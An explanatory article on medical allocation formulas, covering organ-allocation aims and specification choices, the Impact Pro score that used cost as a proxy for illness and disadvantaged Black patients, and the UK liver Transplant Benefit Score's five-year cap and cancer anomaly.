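# Scarce-resource allocation algorithms in medicine and what their failures teach

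## How medicine ranks patients when there is not enough for everyone

Scarce-resource allocation in medicine means choosing which patients receive a treatment when there is not enough for everyone who could benefit. Donor organs are the usual example. About 100,000 people in the United States are on a transplant waiting list at any given time, most of them for a kidney, and surgeons there performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). Intensive-care beds, ventilators in a pandemic, early doses of a vaccine and hours of home care raise the same problem.

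Hospitals, insurers and health agencies now make many of these choices with an allocation formula, a fixed rule or statistical model that ranks patients for the scarce resource. Some formulas are short tables of points, and others are equations fitted to the records of thousands of past patients. Several have ranked people by something other than what their designers cared about.

### Why formulas replaced discretion

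Before medicine used formulas, a doctor or a committee chose who got treatment. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) describes how an expert committee in the 1940s gave the new drug penicillin to American soldiers ahead of civilians, with no public input. In the 1960s, Seattle had far fewer dialysis machines than people with kidney failure, so a committee weighed each candidate's age, sex, occupation, marital status, education, income, future potential and references. After a front-page article in the *New York Times*, critics named it the "God Committee". Persad and colleagues quote one critique that called the Pacific Northwest "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure".

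Discretion caused less visible trouble in transplantation. The US Department of Health and Human Services complained in the Federal Register (1998) that hospitals used different criteria for listing patients and grading how ill they were. It also objected that most organs stayed local, so some patients received one before others who needed it more. About 4,000 people had died waiting for a transplant in 1996. Transplant doctors also face conflicting duties. A doctor is usually responsible for several patients who could all use the same organ, as Zalewska (2015) notes of the UK in *Introduction To Patient Selection And Organ Allocation Policies*. Patients the doctor has never met also have a claim on it.

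US federal rules now call for ranking patients, as far as possible, by "objective and measurable medical criteria" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Allocation of organs*). Until February 2002, the liver list used a more subjective measure, the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score, which included a doctor's grading of fluid in the abdomen and of confusion caused by liver failure. Dogan and Gurakar (2015), in *Liver Transplantation Update*, report that this score was open to manipulation and that livers went to the wrong patients as a result. Its replacement, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), used laboratory results.

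Persad and colleagues argue, however, that there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation. A blood test may help predict when someone will die, but it cannot show whether an early death matters more than decades of life gained by somebody else. With a formula, the people who draft the rule make that judgement instead of clinicians at the bedside. Outsiders can then inspect the rule, which is a real improvement on the Seattle committee, but one drafting mistake affects every patient on the list.

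### Who runs the systems

In the US, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets organ allocation policy. It is a public-private partnership whose members include hospitals, laboratories and professional societies, according to the American Institutes for Research's *Enhancing Accountability and Performance of the Organ Transplant System*. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. A single contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran the whole network for more than 35 years. After Congress passed a reform law in 2023, the OPTN got an independent board. UNOS still operated the computer matching system in December 2025, according to HRSA's *Modernizing the Nation's Organ Donation, Procurement, and Transplantation System*.

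An organ procurement organization (OPO) is a regional body that recovers organs from deceased donors and offers them to transplant centres, the hospitals that list patients and operate on them. When a donor becomes available, the OPO enters the donor's details and requests a ranked list of possible recipients for that donor's organ, which UNOS's *Is it really a list* calls a match run. It then makes offers from the top down. Because each donor has a new list, a patient's place can change from one donor to the next.

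The UK gives more of this responsibility to one public body, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT). It has statutory responsibility for the policies on allocating organs from deceased donors (*Patient Selection and Organ Allocation Policies Review and Approval (Organs)*, NHSBT, 2024) and shares responsibility for the rules on who may join the list. For each organ, an advisory group with clinicians, scientists and lay members proposes the policies.

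### The aims, and why they conflict

Five aims recur in allocation rules, and Persad and colleagues give the case for and against each. One is to treat the most urgent patient first, which fits a strong intuition that we should rescue people who are about to die. But this rule leaves out how well the patient will do afterwards, and liver transplants, for example, work less well in the sickest recipients. It also makes most sense when the shortage is temporary, so that the patient passed over today can have the next organ. In a permanent shortage, giving that patient the next organ means someone else goes without it.

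Saving the most lives seems to need little defence, but it would rule out some things US organ policy has allowed, such as giving one person a heart, lungs and liver that could have saved three people. Saving the most life-years is a different aim, and the two can conflict when patients differ in age or prognosis. If the choice is between one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who would each live another 10, treating the older patients saves more lives, but treating the younger one saves more life-years, 60 against 30. Neither total includes the years each person has already lived.

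A lottery gives everyone an equal chance, needs little information and is hard to corrupt, but it gives someone who would gain four months of life the same chance as someone who would gain 40 years. Some doctors have defended ranking patients by waiting time as a natural lottery. Persad and colleagues think it is worse than a real lottery, because people with money and connections learn of treatments sooner, travel more easily and can join several lists.

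The conflict remains even when everyone agrees on the medical facts. Suppose there is one liver for three patients, and doctors can foresee exactly how long each would live.

| Patient | Survival without the liver | Survival with the liver | Gain | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month | 3 years | 2 years 11 months | 2 weeks |
| B | 2 years | 14 years | 12 years | 5 months |
| C | 5 years | 15 years | 10 years | 3 years |

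Ranking by urgency, meaning how soon a patient is likely to die or deteriorate without the resource, puts A first. Ranking by benefit, the difference the resource makes, puts B first, and ranking by waiting time puts C first. British policy also distinguishes utility from benefit. Zalewska defines "utility" as giving the organ to the person who will live longest after the transplant, which again puts C first, although the liver does more for B. A lottery would give each patient one chance in three. Counting lives doesn't help to choose between them, since one liver goes to one person in every case.

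Actual rules mix these aims. The same section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires rankings that run from most to least medically urgent and policies that seek the best use of organs and avoid futile transplants. Those requirements conflict for a patient like A. Persad and colleagues would drop both urgency and waiting time, and would give the best chances to people between roughly 15 and 40, provided their outlook is good. They answer the charge of age discrimination by pointing out that everyone who is 65 was once 25. Their proposal is one position in an ongoing dispute, so a statistician building a formula starts without agreement on how to rank patients.

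### From an aim to a ranked list

Turning the goal into a ranked list of patients requires a series of choices. Together, these choices make up the specification, the written version of the goal, and each can go wrong in its own way.

The aim of a ranking score may be unclear. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, reviewed 127 articles on US organ allocation and found that the aims differed from organ to organ. The liver score ranks patients by urgency, while one kidney score ranks them by expected survival after the transplant. Some scores serve several aims, which makes it hard to judge whether they succeed.

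The next element is the construct, which is what the designers want to measure, such as need or benefit. "Need" can mean several different quantities, and designers may choose one without realizing it. The benefit of a transplant is the difference between how long a patient would survive with it and without it. A patient's medical record can show only one of these, so designers have to estimate the missing one from data on other people.

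A statistical model learns to predict a recorded quantity, called the target variable or label. The label is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a construct that nobody can measure directly. For example, death within 90 days is a reasonable proxy for the urgency of a liver patient. But a proxy can misrepresent the construct for some patients, as happened when a company used the cost of people's care to measure how much care they needed.

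The time horizon is part of the target variable, and changing it alone can overturn a ranking. If a formula that rewards benefit counts only first-year survival, it ranks A first among the three liver patients. The transplant gains A 11 months in that year and gains B and C nothing, because both would survive the year without it. With a five-year horizon, B gains three years and beats A by one month. C still scores zero, although the transplant would add ten years to C's life. B's lead is secure only when the formula counts survival over each patient's whole life.

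Inputs are the information about each patient that the model uses to make its prediction. They may depend on one doctor's opinion, as with the old liver score, or the same test result may mean different things in different groups of people. They may also be wrong. In the UK, a named individual is responsible for the accuracy of each request to list a patient. Zalewska records that managers had decided not to audit the data routinely, though they kept the right to check it.

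The model then combines the inputs into a score. If there is more than one aim, someone has to choose how much weight each gets. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, the liver patients A, B and C score 10, 4 and 1 for urgency and 2, 10 and 8 for benefit. With equal weights, B ranks first, with 7 points to A's 6. If urgency counts for 70 per cent, A ranks first, with 7.6 points to B's 5.8.

The factor that varies most among candidates tends to decide their order, whatever its official weight. Germany's 1997 transplant law led to a liver system that gave equal weight to waiting time and clinical condition. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that waiting time came to dominate over the years, and that patients with sudden liver failure ran a high risk of dying before they were offered a liver. Deaths on the waiting list rose, partly because the list was growing, and in December 2006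 Germany switched to MELD. Waiting time probably came to dominate because it could keep increasing, while the clinical score had a maximum.

A score that predicts an outcome should also be well calibrated, meaning that its predictions agree with the actual values. Good overall calibration can hide errors within groups. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 20 per cent risk of dying within 90 days, and 40 of them die, as predicted. If 10 of those deaths are in one group of 100 patients and 30 are in the other, the model has doubled the true risk for the first group and understated it by a third for the second. If the ranking goes by urgency, patients in the second group will wait behind people in less danger. A calibration check also compares predictions only with the target variable, so a model that predicts cost accurately will pass even if cost is a poor guide to illness.

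Dale and colleagues conclude more broadly that accurate prediction does not by itself justify using a score to allocate organs. They would treat the score as one input to a wider scheme in which other rules deal with fairness. The attraction is that nobody then has to alter the prediction to correct an injustice that arose elsewhere.

Allocation systems also use cut-offs, some of which determine who gets a score at all. Neuberger, in *Rationing life-saving resources*, separates selection, which governs who joins the list, from allocation, which governs who on the list receives an organ. A health service can list everyone who might benefit, in which case many will have no realistic chance of a transplant, or it can list only those with a reasonable expectation of one. Zalewska notes that most of the patient groups NHSBT consulted preferred the shorter list. Other cut-offs sort listed patients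 into tiers. A tiny difference between patients at a boundary can then mean a large difference in priority, while wide tiers give dissimilar patients the same priority.

A person makes the final decision to accept or decline an organ. US regulations preserve a transplant centre's right to decline, and in the UK the recipient's surgeon decides. This is a sensible safeguard because the surgeon knows things about the donor and patient that the formula leaves out, but it also brings back some of the variation that formulas were supposed to remove. In the Associated Press article carried by ABC News, Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, described a large study that found a 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients received a kidney, partly because some surgeons accept organs that others turn down.

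### When people respond to the formula

All of these faults could occur even if nobody reacted to the formula, but people do react. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. Waiting time, for example, may begin as a fair record of how long someone has been ill enough to need an organ. Once longer waits earn priority, centres have a reason to list patients early, perhaps before they need a transplant, as Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*. Time on the list then reflects the centre's habits as well as the patient's condition.

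Gaming means raising a patient's ranking by changing what a formula measures without changing what it was meant to capture. It may be misreporting, and Persad and colleagues cite centres that misrepresented their patients' health to obtain organs. It can also involve real treatment. OPTN's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* examines the ethics of stepping up a patient's care, without medical need, solely to move that patient up the list. In such cases the record is accurate and the patient has borne the risks of the treatment. The doctor may be doing this to save the patient, not for selfish reasons.

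Anagnostides and colleagues recommend random audits, with penalties for treatment that a centre cannot justify, and formulas that rely less on inputs clinicians can alter. The second remedy can make the formulas less accurate. Age, for example, is easy to verify from an identity document and almost impossible to game, but it is a poor predictor of who will die this week. The treatment a patient is receiving, which doctors control, is a much better predictor.

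## The care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes for patients with several long-term illnesses. Dedicated nurses help these patients coordinate their treatment, and clinics hold extra appointments for them. The help is expensive, so health systems use software that scores patients to choose who gets it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that one of the most widely used scores gave Black patients the same priority as White patients who were considerably healthier. The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, which health systems treated as a measure of need.

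### How the score chose patients

The researchers did not name the product, but Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's Optum division sold to hospitals (*NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, 2019). By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the US each year.

The model used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race.

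The hospital in the study ranked patients by this prediction. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary-care doctors information from the patients' records and asked whether the patients would benefit from the programme.

Health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. They assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would gain the most, so they estimated need instead of benefit. Developers used cost to represent need, which was a natural choice because sicker people generally receive more care and insurers record every payment. Predicting cost was also standard practice. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

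### Equal scores, unequal health

Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm in detail, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, inputs and target variable, along with the patients' later medical records. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015.

They tested calibration by race. If R is the risk score and Y is an outcome, the score is unbiased in this sense when

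E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same score should have the same average outcome. Whether Impact Pro passed this test depended on the outcome chosen, and it very nearly passed when the outcome was cost. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

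The score failed when it was tested against patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers calculated from earlier studies that the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

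The score placed too few Black patients above the 97th percentile, even though they made up 17.7 per cent of that group and only about 12 per cent of the sample. They were much sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions to White patients' 1.2, so a score that tracked illness would have selected even more of them.

To estimate how many more Black patients would rank above the cut-off if there were no health gap there, the researchers ran a simulation. They compared a White patient above the 97th percentile with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the White and Black patients at the margin were equally ill. The group above the cut-off was then 46.5 per cent Black.

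That figure shows the size of the gap, but it does not predict what a better formula would achieve. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, and that information would not be available to any formula in advance.

### Why an accurate prediction was biased

Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. But they cost $1,801 less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions.

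Suppose, as a simplification, that each extra chronic condition adds $1,800 a year to a patient's bills, and that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. A Black patient with five conditions and a White patient with four would cost about the same. A perfect cost model would give them the same score, although the Black patient is sicker. Improving the model's accuracy would not help, since it already predicts cost correctly.

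Leaving out race could not prevent this disparity, because it was in the target variable, cost, and patients' past claims contain plenty of information about how much care they tend to receive. Adding race would probably have changed little, because the predictions already matched actual costs in both groups.

Insured patients still faced obstacles to getting care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to problems with transport, childcare and work that make appointments hard to keep, especially for poorer patients. They also cite evidence of discrimination and of lower trust in doctors. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The spending pattern fits these explanations. Black patients had lower costs for outpatient specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency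 visits and dialysis.

### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. None of them used race. The table shows what share of each outcome occurred among the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile, in data held back from training.

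| Label | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best at predicting its own label, but the differences in predictive performance were modest. The share of Black patients in the top group varied much more, nearly doubling between the first model and the last. A developer who compared the three on accuracy alone would have seen little reason to think the choice of label mattered. The last model's 26.7 per cent is still far below the simulated 46.5 per cent, partly because a real model has to predict illness before it happens.

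*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reached a similar result with a measure called AEquity, which compares how readily a model can learn from different groups' data. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed significantly between Black and White patients when the label was cost. The difference disappeared when the label was active chronic conditions, though racial differences remained among lower-risk patients. Developers could use a check like this to choose a label before building the final model.

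The hospital's other safeguard was the doctor's decision. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but by their own test the difference could easily have been chance (P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the Black share to 26.9 per cent. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as those based on which practice a patient attended, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of the doctors' judgement.

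### What changed afterwards

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after completing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

The researchers and the company then kept the model and its inputs but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the new label included health and the test of bias counted illnesses, but the size of the change shows how much of the problem came from the label.

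New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019, telling it to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or to stop using it. In a statement that Government Technology quoted, the company said the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study had confirmed this, but the statement did not answer the complaint that hospitals were using a cost prediction to decide who was sick enough for extra help.

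The researchers hoped to build better labels into a future version of the product. It is unclear whether hospitals ever received one. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) testified to the US Senate that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that many developers described cost predictions as predictions of "health needs". Obermeyer wanted public insurance programmes to pay only for algorithms whose developers state exactly what the algorithms predict, and to test those predictions on independent data.

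California is replacing cost-based scores across Medi-Cal, its public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which covers more than 13 million people. The state's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (Department of Health Care Services, 2025) describes five models for adults and five for children, each predicting problems in the next 12 months. In each set, two models predict physical and behavioural health crises, such as an unplanned hospital admission or a drug overdose. Two others predict that a patient will go without recommended care, and the fifth predicts housing insecurity. A patient's risk tier is the highest that any model assigns, so a low risk in one area cannot cancel out a high risk in another.

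DHCS limited the top tier to about 10 per cent of members, roughly what health plans could handle. It then set the cut-offs so that each model would identify a similar proportion of the people who went on to have the problem it predicted. In tests on past data, the top tier for adults included 23 per cent of those who later had one of these problems, and somewhat more than half of the people in the tier had one. The agency also compared this proportion across racial, language and other groups. Unlike Impact Pro, the California models include race among their inputs. Health plans must use the new tiers from 1 January 2027, according to DHCS's *About RSST*.

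Even a score with a better label needs checking after launch. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score that predicts hospitalization or death (OncoDaily, *Ravi Parikh*, 2025). Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the predicted outcome, fell by 4 per cent between 2016 and 2021. *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* (HMP Global Learning Network) reports that this led to about 18,000 additional false positives among more than five million veterans.

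### Hospital relief in proportion to revenue

In 2020 the US government used money as a measure of need on a much larger scale. Congress provided $178 billion to help health care providers through the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Department of Health and Human Services gave about half of it to hospitals. Nearly every hospital received 2 per cent of its past net revenue, as Buxbaum (2025) describes in *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients*.

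Revenue was easy to look up, and larger hospitals have larger bills, but revenue also depends on prices and on how well insured the patients are. Two hospitals might treat the same number of equally ill people, with one earning $500 million a year and the other $250 million because more of its patients are uninsured. The 2 per cent rule would give the first $10 million and the second $5 million, although the second probably has smaller reserves.

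Kakani and colleagues studied the effect on US counties in a *JAMA* paper that the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) summarized. The counties with the highest proportion of Black residents received $506 per resident, while other counties received $380. As with the care-management score, the totals seemed to favour Black communities, but among counties with the same level of funding, the disproportionately Black ones had more COVID-19 and hospitals in worse financial condition. "You shouldn't need to be in worse health to get the same funding," Kakani told BloombergQuint (*U.S. Covid Funding Flaw Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities*).

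In addition to the funding based on revenue, the government gave $21 billion to hospitals with many COVID-19 cases and $13 billion to safety-net hospitals, which treat many low-income patients and make little profit. These grants partly explain why Black counties received more per resident. Buxbaum compared 555 hospitals that fell just above or just below the cut-offs for this extra money. The money improved hospitals' finances, but Buxbaum detected no change in their spending or in the care they provided.

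### Whether illness was the right target

Hospitals had a reason to use a score that predicted cost. They ran care-management programmes partly to save money, and some had contracts with insurers that made them responsible for the cost of their patients' care. But these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home. A patient who needs one expensive planned operation will have a high predicted cost but offer little chance of savings.

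Predicting avoidable cost would have suited this aim better. In the label experiment, the model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5 per cent of it, compared with 18.7 per cent for the total-cost model, and its top group contained 50 per cent more Black patients. The model trained on chronic conditions captured 18.2 per cent, so choosing patients by illness would have captured almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model did.

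Recorded illness is also a proxy, with some of the same weaknesses as cost. Diabetes, for example, appears in a patient's record only after someone has tested for it. Black patients in the study were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. If their records therefore left out more illness, the true health gap was larger than the study found, and a label based on diagnoses would correct only part of it.

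California's models for missed care are meant to address this problem. Among other outcomes, they predict whether an adult with no insurance claims in the past two years will also have none in the next year. This could identify people whom both cost and diagnoses miss. It will also flag some healthy people, since claims data cannot distinguish people who don't need a doctor from those who can't get to one.

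Even a perfect measure of illness would not show whether the sickest patients gain the most from the programme, and a randomized trial in Camden, New Jersey, gives reason to doubt that they do. The Camden Coalition, a local health organization, had become known for "hotspotting", or finding people who were repeatedly in hospital and giving them intensive support. After patients went home, nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them, arranged medical appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

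*Health Care Hotspotting* (2020), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports a trial that randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3 per cent of the programme's patients were readmitted to hospital, compared with 61.7 per cent of those receiving usual care. The adjusted difference was 0.82 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.97 to 7.61. The trial therefore found no benefit on its main measure, although it could not rule out a reduction of up to about six percentage points.

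The proportion of the programme's patients admitted to hospital was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. Without a control group, this would have looked like a great success, but the proportion fell by a similar amount in the control group. The Coalition had chosen people during an unusually bad period, and many would have needed less hospital care afterwards anyway. When a programme selects patients at their sickest or most expensive, evaluators can mistake this effect, known as regression to the mean, for a benefit of the programme.

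The trial did not test Impact Pro, and its patients had more complicated lives than most people in care management. Some earlier trials of similar support, mainly among older patients with less complex problems, had found fewer readmissions. The programme also led more patients to receive food assistance, a result that the Camden Coalition's *Randomized controlled trial* also notes. One possible reason for the main result, discussed in Finkelstein (2024), is that coordinating existing services may not be enough for the most complex cases.

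If that is right, a hospital might prevent more admissions by enrolling patients who are less ill. Suppose the programme cuts one patient's risk of admission from 60 to 59 per cent and another's from 30 to 20 per cent. Ranking by need puts the first patient ahead, but the second gains ten times as much. To rank patients by benefit, a health system would need trials large enough to show which kinds of patient improve, and the Camden trial was too small for that. Estimating benefit can also go wrong, as it did when the UK's liver score counted only five years of benefit.

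## The UK liver score that counted only five years of benefit

In March 2018 the UK began ranking most adults waiting for a liver by how much longer each was likely to live with a transplant than without one. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe it in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* as the first scheme they know of to offer organs by a statistical prediction of benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant expected more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. But the formula, the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), counted only five years of benefit, and it gave younger adults much lower scores than older ones who were just as ill.

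### How the score works

Under the old system, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. In November 2013 a working group began comparing alternatives for adults who were not emergency cases. According to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later the group recommended ranking patients by benefit.

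The score applies to livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem tests. Emergency patients come first, followed by several small groups, such as patients with a rare childhood liver cancer. When a liver reaches the main adult list, the computer chooses at random between two queues. The liver has a 90 per cent chance of going to the queue for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, which is ordered by the score. Otherwise it goes to people listed for other reasons, such as unbearable itching, in order of waiting time. The score is not used for livers from donors who died when their circulation stopped, which carry about twice the risk of failure. A nearby centre gets the first offer of these livers and picks the recipient.

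UK surgeons performed 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Of these, 2,389 resulted from offers to patients in the TBS queue, not counting transplants during the first wave of COVID-19, when centres could use a liver for any of their patients.

For each new liver, the computer predicts how long each eligible patient would live with that liver and how long they would live without a transplant. NHSBT's policy calls the first figure utility and the second need, although a higher need figure means that the patient needs the liver less. The score is utility minus need, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

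Both predictions stop at five years. Written as a formula, the score is

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

where S₁(t) is the patient's predicted chance of being alive t years after receiving the liver, and S₀(t) is the chance of being alive after t years without it. Each integral gives the average time that such a patient would live during the five years. If half of all similar patients would die at once and the rest would survive the whole period, the average would be 2.5 years. A patient who would live for another 40 years counts the same as one who would die the day after the five years end.

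The score's inputs describe both the recipient and the donor. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues count 28 inputs, while the 2025 policy lists 16 for the recipient and 6 for the donor. The recipient inputs include age, blood tests of liver and kidney function, fluid in the abdomen and, for people with cancer, the number and size of tumours. The donor inputs include age, diabetes and cause of death.

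### Why older patients came first

Suppose a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old are waiting for the same liver. The figures in this table are invented averages for patients like each of them.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five, without the liver | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Years lived in the next five, with the liver | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| **Gain over five years** | **2.0** | **3.7** |
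| Years lived in total, without the liver | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Years lived in total, with the liver | 33.0 | 15.0 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **30.0** | **14.3** |

The score ranks the 62-year-old well ahead, although the 30-year-old would gain more than twice as many years of life. Both patients do about equally well in the five years after a transplant, so their scores differ only because the younger one would survive longer without one. The younger patient's advantage comes almost entirely after those five years.

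Extending the horizon to ten years might not change the order. In this example, the 30-year-old lives 2.3 years longer than the 62-year-old without a transplant. The younger patient therefore ranks higher only if the horizon is long enough for their survival after the operation to exceed the older patient's by more than 2.3 years. If most recipients of both ages survive the first decade, that will probably take more than ten years.

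The developers chose five years because, in their words quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, "data were readily available" for that length of follow-up and not for longer. Like the developers who used cost to represent illness, they settled for what the records contained. Longer follow-up would also have had a drawback, because the data would have come from people who had their operations longer ago, when treatment may have been different.

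Researchers later measured the effect of age using the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the UK waiting list. The researchers used realistic synthetic data for the other information the score requires, calculated the predictions, and compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. They measured severity with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a blood-test formula that centres had used to judge need under the old system.

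| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, within five years | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by UKELD and by the American and European versions of the MELD score, yet the older group's median TBS was nearly twice as high. Three-quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116, and three-quarters of the younger ones scored below 1,095. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease, to score that high.

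These results also raise the question of whether younger patients really survive so much longer without a transplant. Waiting-list records are poor evidence on this, because people leave the list when they receive a liver. If centres used to operate quickly on young patients who were deteriorating, the records of long waits would come mostly from young patients who were stable, and a model fitted to those records could overestimate how long young patients survive without a transplant. Better data might correct that error, but even perfect five-year predictions would leave out most of what a 30-year-old stands to gain.

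### A benefit score that mostly measured urgency

The cap had another effect, on patients of every age. About 85 per cent of recipients live for at least five years after a transplant. If the deaths of the rest were spread evenly over those five years, they would live an average of 2.5 years, and the average for all recipients, counted up to the cap, would be about 4.6 years. Narayanan and colleagues put the actual figure at about 4.5 years for most groups of patients.

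If only 75 per cent of a group survive five years, their average survival within that period is still about 4.4 years. Ten more deaths per hundred patients matter a great deal to a surgeon but lower the score by only three months, whereas predicted survival without a transplant can differ between patients by years. The Scottish data show the same pattern. Among patients aged 60 or over, the middle half of the predictions spanned 65 days for survival with a transplant and 329 days for survival without one. In the younger group, the ranges were 89 and 716 days.

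Subtracting one prediction from the other therefore ranks patients mostly by how soon they would die if they stayed on the list. As in the German liver system, the part of the score that varied most decided the order. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the main reason for adopting the new score was supposed to be that it included survival after the transplant. A 62-year-old and a 30-year-old with the same chance of dying on the list would have scored about the same, even though the 30-year-old had decades more to gain.

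In the example above, urgency is a reason to favour the 62-year-old, who will probably die within a year without a transplant, while the 30-year-old can wait for another liver. But new patients with higher scores keep joining the list, so the younger patient may not reach the top in time. Waiting also causes harm that a survival model does not measure. One patient, who received a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, was too ill to work by the second year. "I wasn't living; I was existing," the patient wrote in a statement included in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025).

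### Cancer that appeared to lengthen life

The developers built separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, using separate sources of data. When researchers ran the same patient through both models, the cancer model predicted longer survival without a transplant, so having a tumour made a patient seem to need a liver less.

Suppose the non-cancer model predicts that a patient will survive 1.5 years on the list, while the cancer model predicts 3 years from the same blood tests, age and other details. If survival with a transplant is 4.5 years in either case, a cancer diagnosis cuts the patient's score from 3 to 1.5. In the scheme's first three years, excluding the COVID-19 interruption, the TBS rarely allocated a liver to anyone with cancer.

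The two models were probably built on patients who differed in ways the inputs did not capture. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients with cancer may have been younger or otherwise healthier. They compare the result with a well-known model that rated people with asthma as less likely to develop complications from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. Developers noticed the problem before anyone used the model.

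The liver anomaly was harder to see. Each of the UK models was an ordinary regression, and neither compared patients with cancer to patients without it, so a doctor reading the weights in either one would have found nothing strange about cancer. The comparison happened only when the computer put both groups into a single queue. To find the fault, someone had to invent a patient, calculate the score, change the diagnosis and calculate it again.

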